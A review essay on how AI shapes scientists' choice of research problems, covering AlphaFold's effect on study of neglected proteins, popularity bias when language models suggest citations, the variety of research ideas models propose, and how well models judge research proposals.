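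Bekkerman and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because AI-assisted physics papers can be more alike than other physics papers while physics as a whole stays equally varied. Random pairs of papers are also a poor way to detect a small cluster. If 0.75 percent of papers involve AI, only about one random pair in 18,000 contains two of them. At 5 percent, one in 400 would. Even very similar AI-assisted papers would therefore barely affect the average similarity of papers in their field. Bekkerman and colleagues' results are good evidence against a large, general narrowing, but they provide little evidence on whether AI users crowd together.

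### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

AlphaFold is a better test of cause and effect because its predictions arrived suddenly. Working out a protein's shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for 365,000 proteins, and a year later it had released more than 200 million. Biologists could then look up the likely shape of almost any protein, including thousands that hardly anyone had studied.

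*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) tracks research on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Experiments had already determined the shapes of about 8 percent of the proteins in the source database. AlphaFold added little information about these, so they served as the comparison group. Before AlphaFold's release, research on the two groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the comparison group, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. These figures exclude papers written mainly to report a protein's shape.

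In a study of fertilization, an AI prediction led biologists to an obscure protein. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer to be fertilized, but not how Bouncer recognizes sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The team used this prediction to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and recognize Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea.

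The shift is far too small to even out attention, since the solved proteins had on average received 9 to 18 times as many papers as the unsolved ones. It is also unclear how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins were about 50 percent more likely than others to cite AlphaFold, as would be expected if it had prompted some of them. But only about 2 percent of all the protein papers cited it, so either many scientists used the predictions without citing them, or something else was also drawing attention to these proteins. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, although that estimate was imprecise.

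Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a related change in research on human genes. They used Stoeger and colleagues' model, which predicts how much research a gene will attract, to list 6,981 genes as possibly understudied. Among papers that drew on knowledge of protein structures, the share dealing with these genes had been falling for years. After 2021 it leveled off, ending up 3.24 percentage points above its earlier trend.

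### Disagreement over new protein structures

AlphaFold's effect on the experiments that determine protein shapes is more disputed. Sun and colleagues grouped proteins with similar sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and counted a target as new if nobody had previously determined the shape of a protein in its group. The share of new targets fell by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold's release. The decline then stopped, mainly among proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicted with confidence and in papers that cited it.

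Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with similar researchers who didn't. The AlphaFold group submitted 49 percent more first-ever protein structures and had 53 percent higher odds of finding a structure with a new kind of fold. They may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with, but researchers who took up other new methods showed no such advantage, so a general taste for new technology is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

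Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 530,495 proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For proteins it covered fully, the number of experimental structures rose by 41 percent after AlphaFold's release, and follow-up work on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64 percent. The number of first structures didn't increase, and proteins solved for the first time tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. Structures from new protein families became less common. Laboratories were using the predictions to study finer details of familiar proteins, such as how they change shape or bind to a drug.

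This doesn't contradict Hill and Stein, who counted papers about proteins rather than counting experimental structures. With a good prediction, a biologist can study what an obscure protein does without paying for an experiment to find its shape. Papers can therefore cover a wider range of proteins even if the archive of experimental structures doesn't.

The conflict with Sun and colleagues is harder to resolve, because they also counted structures. Some of it may arise because they grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70 percent identical, so a "new" target could still be a fairly close relative of a solved protein. They also measured the change against a straight-line trend, but a falling share has to level off eventually. Laboratories were reopening after the pandemic at about the same time. Mohnen and Gans avoid these problems by comparing proteins in the same years. But proteins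 that AlphaFold predicts well differ in many ways from those it predicts badly, and Mohnen and Gans could adjust for only some of these differences.

Mohnen and Gans also worry that later AI systems, which are trained on experimental structures, may be less reliable for unfamiliar protein families if laboratories solve fewer proteins from them. A tool could then help biologists study obscure proteins now but leave a narrower range of data for training later tools.

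### When a tool favors unfamiliar work

A system trained on well-studied proteins can still lead scientists to neglected ones, and Sun and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A scientist chooses one project, weighing its chance of success, its value and its cost. The tool's effect on that choice depends on whether it multiplies the chance of success by a larger factor for familiar projects or for unfamiliar ones.

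Take a familiar project worth 10 units if it succeeds and an unfamiliar one worth 25, with equal costs:

| | Familiar project: chance of success and average value | Unfamiliar project: chance of success and average value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 60%, 6.0 units | 10%, 2.5 units |
| Tool that helps more with familiar work | 90%, 9.0 units | 11%, 2.8 units |
| Tool that helps more with unfamiliar work | 72%, 7.2 units | 30%, 7.5 units |

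Only the last tool makes the unfamiliar project the better choice, even though the familiar project still has by far the higher chance of success. A tool can therefore lead scientists to choose neglected subjects by improving the chance of success there enough, even if it works better on other subjects.

Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold resembles the last tool because it captured general rules about how proteins fold. They contrast it with molecular replacement, an older technique for interpreting X-ray data that starts from the known shape of a similar protein and so is of little use for a protein without known relatives. AlphaFold's predictions can now serve as the starting model for such proteins. Hill and Stein studied researchers who used molecular replacement and reported their starting model. By early 2024, more than half of those working on proteins without a close solved relative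 had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 percent of those working on proteins with a close solved relative.

Many of the AI-assisted papers that Hao and colleagues counted probably used programs that scientists had trained on data from their own subject. Such programs can't help where there are no data. AlphaFold's developers had already trained it and gave away predictions for nearly every known protein, so biologists could use it without first collecting a large dataset. This difference may explain why AI-assisted papers as a whole look concentrated while AlphaFold seems to have spread at least some research more widely.

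### Evidence that would establish cause

A funder could test whether AI narrows a field by giving training, computing time and technical help to randomly chosen subfields. It would then compare the range of topics in all their papers, including those written without AI, with the range in subfields that received no help. Choosing individual scientists at random would show whether they changed topics, but it could miss crowding, which depends on what everyone else in the subfield chooses. Researchers could also compare two similar subjects when only one suddenly gains a large public dataset, to see whether scientists move into that subject from elsewhere and which questions they leave behind.

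AlphaFold's database omits proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, which creates a small natural experiment. Hill and Stein compared unsolved proteins of 10 to 50 amino acids on either side of this cutoff. Research increased much more on the proteins that received predictions, but the estimated relative increase for 2024 ranged from twofold to 200-fold, too wide a range to be of much use. The developers of a future tool could get a clearer answer by releasing its predictions in random order over a year or two, although this would delay some useful research.

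## Which papers language models choose to cite

AI can also influence scientists' choice of problems by changing what they read. Many scientists now ask large language models to suggest references, search the literature or draft a paper's review of earlier work. If the models repeatedly cite famous papers, those papers will get even more attention, and scientists will be less likely to come across obscure ones.

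Language models may have a popularity bias, a tendency to select much-cited or much-studied items more often than a stated baseline would. This bias can have three sources. Suppose a chemist asks a model for papers on battery electrodes and gets a much-cited one. The model may have recalled the paper from its training data, where the title appeared thousands of times. A search tool may have ranked it near the top of the results. Or the model may have picked it from 30 abstracts it was given. The source matters because, for example, better search results won't help if the model would pick the same paper from any list.

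### What models remember

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) tested which references GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produces from memory. The researchers gave it the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as the paper had, without letting it search. About 43 percent of its 274,951 references matched a real publication. More than 60 percent of those matches were among the most-cited 1 percent of works in their field and year, over twice the proportion in the papers' own reference lists.

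This result could be misleading, because a model is more likely to get a famous paper's title right, and references whose titles GPT-4o garbled dropped out of the comparison. To allow for this, Algaba and colleagues compared the matches with an equal number of the most-cited works from each paper's own reference list, and the matches still had more citations. Invented references also tend to name famous scientists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines nonexistent references in real papers. The real people named as authors in these references had 58.3 percent more citations than those named in comparable genuine references.

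*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) audited 69,557 references that ten language models generated on topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Among the references that existed, the median citation count ranged from 359 to about 1,130 depending on the model, while the median paper in these fields had 50 to 100 citations. But the prompts asked for the "most important and influential papers" on a topic or for the most significant recent advances, so a good answer would be full of famous papers.

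Naser also compared the models with the literature as a whole rather than with human authors, which makes the models' bias look much larger. If 25 percent of scientists' references and 60 percent of a model's were to the top 1 percent of papers, the model would cite those papers 60 times as often as a random draw would. But scientists would already cite them 25 times as often, so the model would have multiplied their bias by only 2.4.

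One of the audit's practical suggestions, to keep only references that several models name, could make the bias worse. When at least three models named the same reference, it was real 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent when only one did. This filter would remove most of the fabrications, but probably also many real but obscure papers that only one model names.

### Replacing a scientist's citation

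For *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues removed nearly 64,000 sentences containing citations, one at a time, from 1,746 papers presented at three 2025 conferences on language processing. They gave six models the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side of the gap, and asked them to write a replacement sentence citing the same number of works as the original.

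The models generally chose works 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones scientists had chosen for the same purpose. The gap was much smaller in sentences that contrasted a paper with earlier work, where two models chose less-cited works than the scientists had. Part of the gap may exist because the 1,746 papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the scientists could cite very recent work that was missing from that data and had gathered few citations.

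Age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers (*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, 2025). The median work GPT-4 suggested had 1,326 more citations than the median work cited in the papers themselves, and a gap remained after they allowed for publication year.

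The replacement sentences were also less critical. About 19 percent of the scientists' citations disputed earlier work or contrasted it with their own, compared with 11 to 17 percent of the models'. The models replaced a critical sentence with another critical one only 35 to 51 percent of the time. Live web search made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's tone, though Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it changed how famous the chosen works were. Less criticism could affect which problems scientists choose, because readers who learn that two groups got conflicting results also learn that there is something left to study.

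However, the models were less likely than scientists to cite people in the scientist's own social circle. Scientists cited themselves or a direct co-author 7 to 10 percent of the time, while no model cited those people more than 1.6 percent of the time. The prompts left out the authors' names, so the models had little way of identifying them or their co-authors. But GPT-4o was given the names in the test of 10,000 papers, and it still suggested fewer of the authors' own works than the authors had cited.

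Scientists who let a language model choose their citations may cite fewer friends, but the field as a whole may cite a narrower range of work. A hundred scientists who each cite their own colleagues will together cover many different circles, while a model may lead them all to the same famous papers.

### What a search tool shows

The best evidence on search suggests the opposite. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the February 2023 launch of Bing Chat, a search tool built on GPT-4. Using records of 246 million views and downloads from arXiv, a large collection of preprints, they compared visitors from Bing with visitors from Google. After the launch, Bing's visitors opened newer and less-cited papers, and 26 percent more books, than the comparison with Google would predict.

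Kusumegi and colleagues also found that after authors began using language models to write, the works they cited were slightly newer and no more highly cited than those they had cited before. The researchers don't claim to have established cause and effect. Their data end in June 2024, before research agents, which can run many searches by themselves, became common.

*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a literature search system in which a language model writes search queries and a database returns starting papers. The system then follows citation links from those papers, and a ranking program sorts everything it has collected. Compared with an ordinary database search, the system found about ten times as many of the works that scientists had cited.

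Following citation links can favor famous papers even if the model has no preference for them. If a system reads the reference lists of 20 papers picked at random from a field, it has an 88 percent chance of finding a work cited by one in ten papers in that field, but only an 18 percent chance of finding a work cited by one in a hundred. The final ranking might correct this, but only for papers the system found.

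Researchers need to know what an agent could have opened, as well as what it did open, to tell whether search or judgment is responsible. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes this distinction for agents' conclusions, using a method that estimates what the whole pool of available documents supports while allowing for how the agent chose which ones to open. In one public research agent, the method's error was 60 percent lower than that of averaging the opened documents. A similar audit could compare the citation counts of the papers an agent opened with those of the papers it passed over.

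### Picking from a list

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether signs of prestige affect which papers language models recommend. The researchers asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers for each of 250 questions, showing them each paper's title, abstract, journal or conference, citation count and authors. When the researchers swapped the prestige details between high- and low-status papers, leaving the titles and abstracts alone, about 39 percent of the recommendations changed. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently twice, but they tended to favor the papers that now looked more prestigious.

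In a pilot test with three small models, the prestige of the journal or conference mattered most, and citation counts mattered much less. Models may therefore appear to favor highly cited papers partly because they favor well-known journals. Mild instructions to ignore prestige made the three most advanced models more sensitive to it.

A model's choice of which paper to cite can also depend on the other papers on the list. In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) changed only whether the authors' names were male or female. GPT-4o favored male names when the list was unbalanced, and several models tended to favor whichever gender was in the majority. No model favored either gender when the list was evenly split. If the same happens with topics, a search tool that returns mostly papers on popular topics could influence both which papers a model can choose from and which of those it chooses.

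Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, removed the signs of prestige from 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small neural network to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, reassigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts. Each prompt showed 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and asked for a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten of them.

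The baseline was indifferent choice. For each prompt, a computer drew papers at random from the same panel of 30, taking as many as the model had cited. A model that cites ten papers in each of 120 prompts makes 1,200 citations, or ten per paper on average. Under indifferent choice, the 12 most-cited papers, the top tenth, get 15.6 percent of the citations by luck alone, instead of 10 percent.

The models gave 23.3 to 30.2 percent of their citations to the most-cited tenth of papers. At the upper end, those 12 papers averaged about 30 citations each, though a typical paper appeared in only about 30 prompts. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. If a model chose at random, a paper that appeared 30 times would have only about a 1 in 190,000 chance of never being cited.

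The models' preferences were also similar, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between pairs of models. They were only slightly more similar for models from the same company than for models from different companies.

This agreement limits what anyone can gain by mixing models. Suppose a fraction *c* of each model's preference is common to all of them and the rest is its own. In a simplified version of the researchers' result, an equal mixture of *L* models keeps this share of the excess overlap between reference lists, meaning the overlap beyond what indifferent choice would produce:

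*c* + (1 − *c*)/*L*

Mixing all eleven models left 72 percent of the excess, which corresponds to a *c* of about 0.69. By this formula, even a thousand similar models would leave 69 percent. Alemohammad and colleagues' best unequal mixture left 55 percent, mainly because it dropped the eight models that concentrated most. The best single model left 60 percent.

The preference depended on what the abstracts said rather than how they were worded. When the researchers had other models reword every title and abstract, GPT-5 mini still favored the same papers. All the models tended to prefer papers about the core method to papers applying it to areas such as speech or video. This may be partly reasonable, because the prompts asked about knowledge distillation in general.

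### The comparison with experts

To find out whether any competent reader would make the same choices, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the prompts to eight researchers who knew the subject.

| Who chose, on the same 53 prompts | Share of citations going to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Eight experts, combined | 18.9% | 2 |
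| Indifferent choice | 18.7% | 1.6 on average |

The experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote a text. But the models' choices were about as concentrated when they only selected papers, so the writing doesn't explain the difference between the models and the experts.

The more serious problem is that one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts. This person's choices were also close to indifferent, so the combined result isn't just eight experts' favorites canceling out. But it is strange for someone who knows a field to have almost no favorites in it. The experts' choices on half the prompts hardly predicted their choices on the other half. They may have been open-minded, or tired, or deliberately varying their picks after seeing the same abstracts many times. I'd want to see 20 or 30 experts do ten prompts each before concluding that human readers spread their attention more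 evenly than models.

Scientists normally see names, journals and citation counts when they choose papers, and their choices concentrate heavily on famous work. The experiment shows that models' choices are concentrated even without these cues, but it can't show how models compare with scientists at work.

### Amplifying or reproducing a bias

A model *amplifies* popularity bias if it favors popular papers more than scientists do on the same task, and only *reproduces* the bias if it favors them about as much. Models working from memory can be said to amplify it, because GPT-4, GPT-4o and the six models that replaced scientists' citations mostly chose more highly cited works than the scientists had.

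The audit of ten models and the experiment that swapped prestige details don't show that models favor prestigious or highly cited papers more than people do. Prestige sways human readers too, and neither study tested them for comparison. For search, the Bing data suggest that AI may even reduce the bias. The experiment with 120 papers shows that models concentrate on the same papers, but not that they prefer highly cited ones, since every paper had between 50 and 500 citations and the models couldn't see the counts.

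Even where the models clearly differ from scientists, the scientists' choices aren't necessarily better. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, a language model judged only 51 percent of human citations at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent of the papers chosen by the best automated rankings. A language model may overrate automated choices, but scientists do cite papers for reasons other than relevance, such as crediting software.

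Language models could narrow a field's reading even if none is more biased than a typical scientist. Scientists favor somewhat different papers, depending on where they trained and whom they know. If thousands of them rely on a few models that suggest nearly the same papers, their reading could become more alike.

Biased citation can lead to biased problem choice, but the two are different. A biologist studying a gene that nobody has worked on will still cite famous papers for her methods, and a scientist working on the most crowded topic in the field can cite obscure ones. Whether the models' own research ideas are narrow is also a separate question. Citation bias affects problem choice only if scientists would have chosen different questions after reading the papers they missed. A university could test this by randomly giving some new doctoral students a search tool that favors little-cited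 papers, then comparing their thesis topics with those of students who used the ordinary version.

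## The research ideas language models propose and prefer

Language models that cite the same famous papers could still suggest varied questions. Two large studies from 2026 tested this, with results that seem to conflict. In one, the newer models proposed hypotheses as varied as those of human scientists. In the other, models' research proposals mostly repeated one another unless the researchers assigned topics. A likely reason for the difference is that scientists had already chosen the questions in the first study, whereas the models in the second had to choose their own.

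### Hypotheses from scientists' own puzzles

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, started with 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. They used a language model to extract the puzzle behind each paper, the background facts and its authors' hypotheses. After discarding material that gave the hypotheses away, they showed the puzzle and background to 26 models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the paper's authors had proposed. Nineteen were chat models, which answer straight away, and seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

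The team measured variety by turning each hypothesis into coordinates and calculating how widely the hypotheses spread around their puzzles. The chat models' hypotheses clustered in a narrow region, and different chat models often proposed similar ideas for the same paper. The reasoning models' hypotheses covered a wider region, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

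Coordinates capture meaning only roughly. "Vitamin D lowers blood pressure" and "vitamin D raises blood pressure" could have similar coordinates although they predict opposite effects. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate the things a hypothesis is about from the relationship it proposes between them.

A clearer difference was that the models predicted the absence of an expected effect less often than scientists did. A psychologist might predict, for example, that a popular memory game doesn't improve memory. Scientists proposed such a null hypothesis in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where scientists had proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Showing the models the paper's introduction or letting them search the web didn't close the gap.

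Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned this habit from a literature that leaves out most null results. Another possible cause is the later training that makes models agreeable to users, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more nulls. The human authors also had the advantage of describing finished research, so some may have settled on "no effect" only after finding none.

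The wider literature has changed in the same direction. In medicine and the social sciences, the share of abstracts with no null statement was falling before ChatGPT's release and has risen since. AI-suggested hypotheses could be one reason, but larger datasets could be another, because they make significant effects easier to find.

### What scientists were willing to pursue

The team sent each author five of the AI hypotheses for their own paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Authors rated each hypothesis on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

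Scientists cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher. An extra point of feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point of novelty added 0.12. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel.

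Bao and colleagues take this as a sign of risk aversion, but the survey can't show that, because nobody asked the scientists how much each hypothesis would be worth if true. Novelty is a poor measure of that worth, since a new idea can be trivial. The scientists' preference for ideas like their own is better evidence of conservatism, though these are also the ideas they have the equipment and skills to test.

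Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses no less novel, feasible or probable. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the highly cited ones may have distrusted AI more, or they may have had enough ideas of their own.

Scientists' preference for familiar problems could narrow research even if language models suggest varied ideas. If a model offers a biologist ten hypotheses and she tests only the one closest to her last paper, the other nine may never be published.

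### When models choose the question

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models much more freedom. They built agents from six language models and let them search papers published by the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science. Each agent wrote a research proposal, and the team compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that human researchers published in the same areas from January to August 2026.

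A language model summarized the idea in each paper or proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model then judged, part by part, whether similar documents had the same content. Parts that rarely match count for more. If a fraction *p* of human papers match a similar human paper on some part, the weight of that part is

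−log₂ *p*

Most papers share a type of contribution with a similar one, so that part counts for almost nothing. The weights of the other four in one area, machine learning systems, work out as follows:

| Part of the idea | Human papers that match another human paper | Weight | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 1.8 | 16% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 1.2 | 11% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 4.6 | 40% |
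| Research plan | 7.2% | 3.8 | 33% |

The *matching* score is the weighted share of human papers' parts that also appear in at least one similar proposal. The *diversity* score is the weighted share of a proposal's parts that don't appear in any similar proposal from the same group. A proposal that shares its problem and motivation with another, but has its own approach and plan, would score about 73 percent for diversity.

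Zhong and colleagues also compared the documents' reference lists. For each pair of documents, they divided the number of works that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites, so two documents with 20 references each and five in common would overlap by 5/35, or 14 percent. Citation diversity was higher when documents cited many papers but had few in common.

The team tested agents with different amounts of guidance. Unguided agents knew only which area they were working in. Others received a topic but still had to find a problem within it. The table gives the diversity of ideas for two of the six models:

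| Research area | Human papers | K2 Horizon, unguided | K2 Horizon, assigned topics | Qwen3.8-27B, unguided | Qwen3.8-27B, assigned topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 85% | 49% | 83% | 32% | 74% |
| Code generation | 87% | 61% | 77% | 46% | 67% |
| World models | 84% | 66% | 80% | 37% | 66% |
| Automated research | 88% | 38% | 80% | 18% | 59% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was even more repetitive, at 13 to 19 percent without guidance. Assigning topics to the agents widened their reading even more than it widened their ideas. With assigned topics, four of the six models had more diverse citations than the human researchers, by up to three times, but no model's ideas were as diverse as the humans' ideas.

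A separate count shows that unguided agents take up few questions. In automated research, the human papers dealt with 200 different tasks, while the same number of unguided proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash dealt with 36. Assigning topics to the agents raised their count to 125. Giving them a list of the most common topics, with each one's share of recent papers, raised it only from 36 to 39.

One model answering the same request hundreds of times is a little like one scientist doing so, while the human papers came from thousands of people with different training. This puts the models at a disadvantage, but the comparison is realistic if many laboratories give the same model an open-ended request for ideas.

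Agents were also bad at anticipating what human researchers would do. If the human level is how closely the 2026 papers match one another, agents reached about 26 percent of it for citations and 18 percent for ideas, averaged over every model, area and type of guidance. Unguided K2 Horizon agents reached 7 to 17 percent for ideas, and assigning them topics raised that only to between 9 and 20 percent. Each group had just 300 proposals, far fewer than there were human papers, which made matches less likely. But the scores remained well below the human level when Zhong and colleagues ran two of the models until they had as many proposals as there were papers.

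Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions a community works on but miss its approaches. The results for individual parts of an idea only partly support this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, missed most of the problems as well as the approaches. It matched the problems of only 1 to 4 percent of human papers, while 19 to 28 percent of human papers shared a problem with another human paper.

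### Why the two studies disagree about variety

Bao and colleagues gave the models thousands of different puzzles, each chosen by a scientist, and asked them only to suggest answers, so most of the variety in the questions came from people. The unguided agents in *IdeaTaste* had to find their own questions, and they kept finding the same ones.

The best evidence for this explanation is that assigning topics, which made the second study more like the first, brought diversity much closer to the human level. Other differences may contribute, since the studies covered different fields and models, and two proposals with distant coordinates can still share a problem or an approach.

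Ideas on different topics can also take the same form. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted ideas by the kind of opportunity they pursue and the kind of research they involve. Language models concentrated on connecting existing lines of work and on synthesis, while human researchers found gaps in a wider variety of ways. If a model proposed combining two methods in cancer research and two others in astronomy, a measure based on subject matter would count these as very different ideas.

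### Whether models should match human choices

Low agreement with human researchers is a fault only if the researchers chose their problems well. If scientists herd, an agent could get a perfect score by proposing the same popular problems. In a similar test covering human genes, for example, an agent that proposed another study of TP53 would score well because many scientists will publish on it, but a proposal for the first study of a neglected gene would probably match nothing.

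Zhong and colleagues accept that matching describes agreement with a community and doesn't measure scientific merit. In their results, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked. They asked 11 reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper averaged 47, compared with 54 for those that did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

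This is reasonable evidence about the typical proposal, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Reviewers judged 86 percent of the proposals and 39 percent of the papers to be AI-generated, so any prejudice against AI would have lowered the proposals' scores more. The papers describe projects that people had completed and chosen to release, while nobody had removed the proposals that would fail. Reviewers can also undervalue unusual ideas, as the Harvard grant experiment suggested. If one unmatched proposal in a hundred were a major missed opportunity, a sample of 48 would probably contain none.

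### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Ratings of untested ideas can be misleading. In an earlier experiment, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) asked 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language processing. Each was randomly assigned an idea from a human expert or from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and spent about 100 hours on it. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

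| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 and 4.9 | 5.8 and 4.7 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | 4.8 and 4.8 | 6.0 and 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 and 4.0 | 5.4 and 3.4 |

The AI ideas started clearly ahead, but the human ideas finished slightly ahead. When Si and colleagues treated each idea, rather than each review, as one data point, the human lead was small enough to be due to chance.

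Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The weak relationship between an idea's scores before and after the work was done may stay relevant for longer, and is a reason to be careful with any ranking of untested ideas, including the expected-success scores in *IdeaTaste*.

### Models as judges of research

If models judge research, their preferences could affect which questions get support. Bao and colleagues asked several models to rate hypotheses that scientists had also rated. The correlation between the models' and scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. Scientists gave weak ideas very low scores, while the models rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale. The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The authors never rated their own hypotheses, so there are no human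 ratings to check this result against.

A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it correctly predicted 69 percent of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel. But such a model learns scientists' current tastes. If its developers trained it on what scientists were willing to pursue, it would reproduce scientists' preference for familiar ideas.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 published articles from 15 health and life science journals for rigor, originality and significance. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to articles about patients, students and surveys. For example, the word "virus" appeared in 8.7 percent of the higher-scoring half of the articles but 3.2 percent of the lower-scoring half.

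The virus research may really have been better, and Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles to check this against. But he also found that the second model, Gemma 3 27B, gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research. The two models' scores can't both be accurate about how such work compares with other research, so at least one model is biased. Scores also varied with style, and the word most strongly associated with a high score from GPT-OSS-120B was "we".

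If a university used such scores in promotions, its scientists could have a reason to switch from patient surveys to cell biology. Human assessors may already create a similar incentive, since Thelwall notes that experts in a British national assessment seemed to give lower scores to education and qualitative research.

Choosing between proposals is closer to what a funder does. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on this task with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

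The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60 percent of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing. Other researchers agreed with the choice an estimated 77 percent of the time. But before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, researchers had agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, so experts also find the task hard.

Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 agreed with researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

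### Choosing experiments and choosing goals

Models do much better when someone gives them a goal and a way to measure progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. At least two experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt was the standard for comparison.

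The main measure is how much computing time each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's time / model's time

If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The difference was mostly due to the expert's salary.

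The model won without inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model check 540 final submissions from 18 models, and it found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either. About 72 percent of those combined existing methods, 20 percent followed a standard recipe, and 8 percent modified a known component. The lack of invention may therefore be due as much to the tasks as to AI.

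Real research often has no clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks. The experts could also see the scoring method, so 0.54 underestimates how the model would compare with experts under the same conditions.

Even in this harder version, someone else had chosen the problem. Opus 5.5 might be the better choice for finding out which training data make a medical image classifier more accurate, but the test doesn't show whether it would drop the classifier at the right time and study something else. Jaffe and Sherburn state that they didn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

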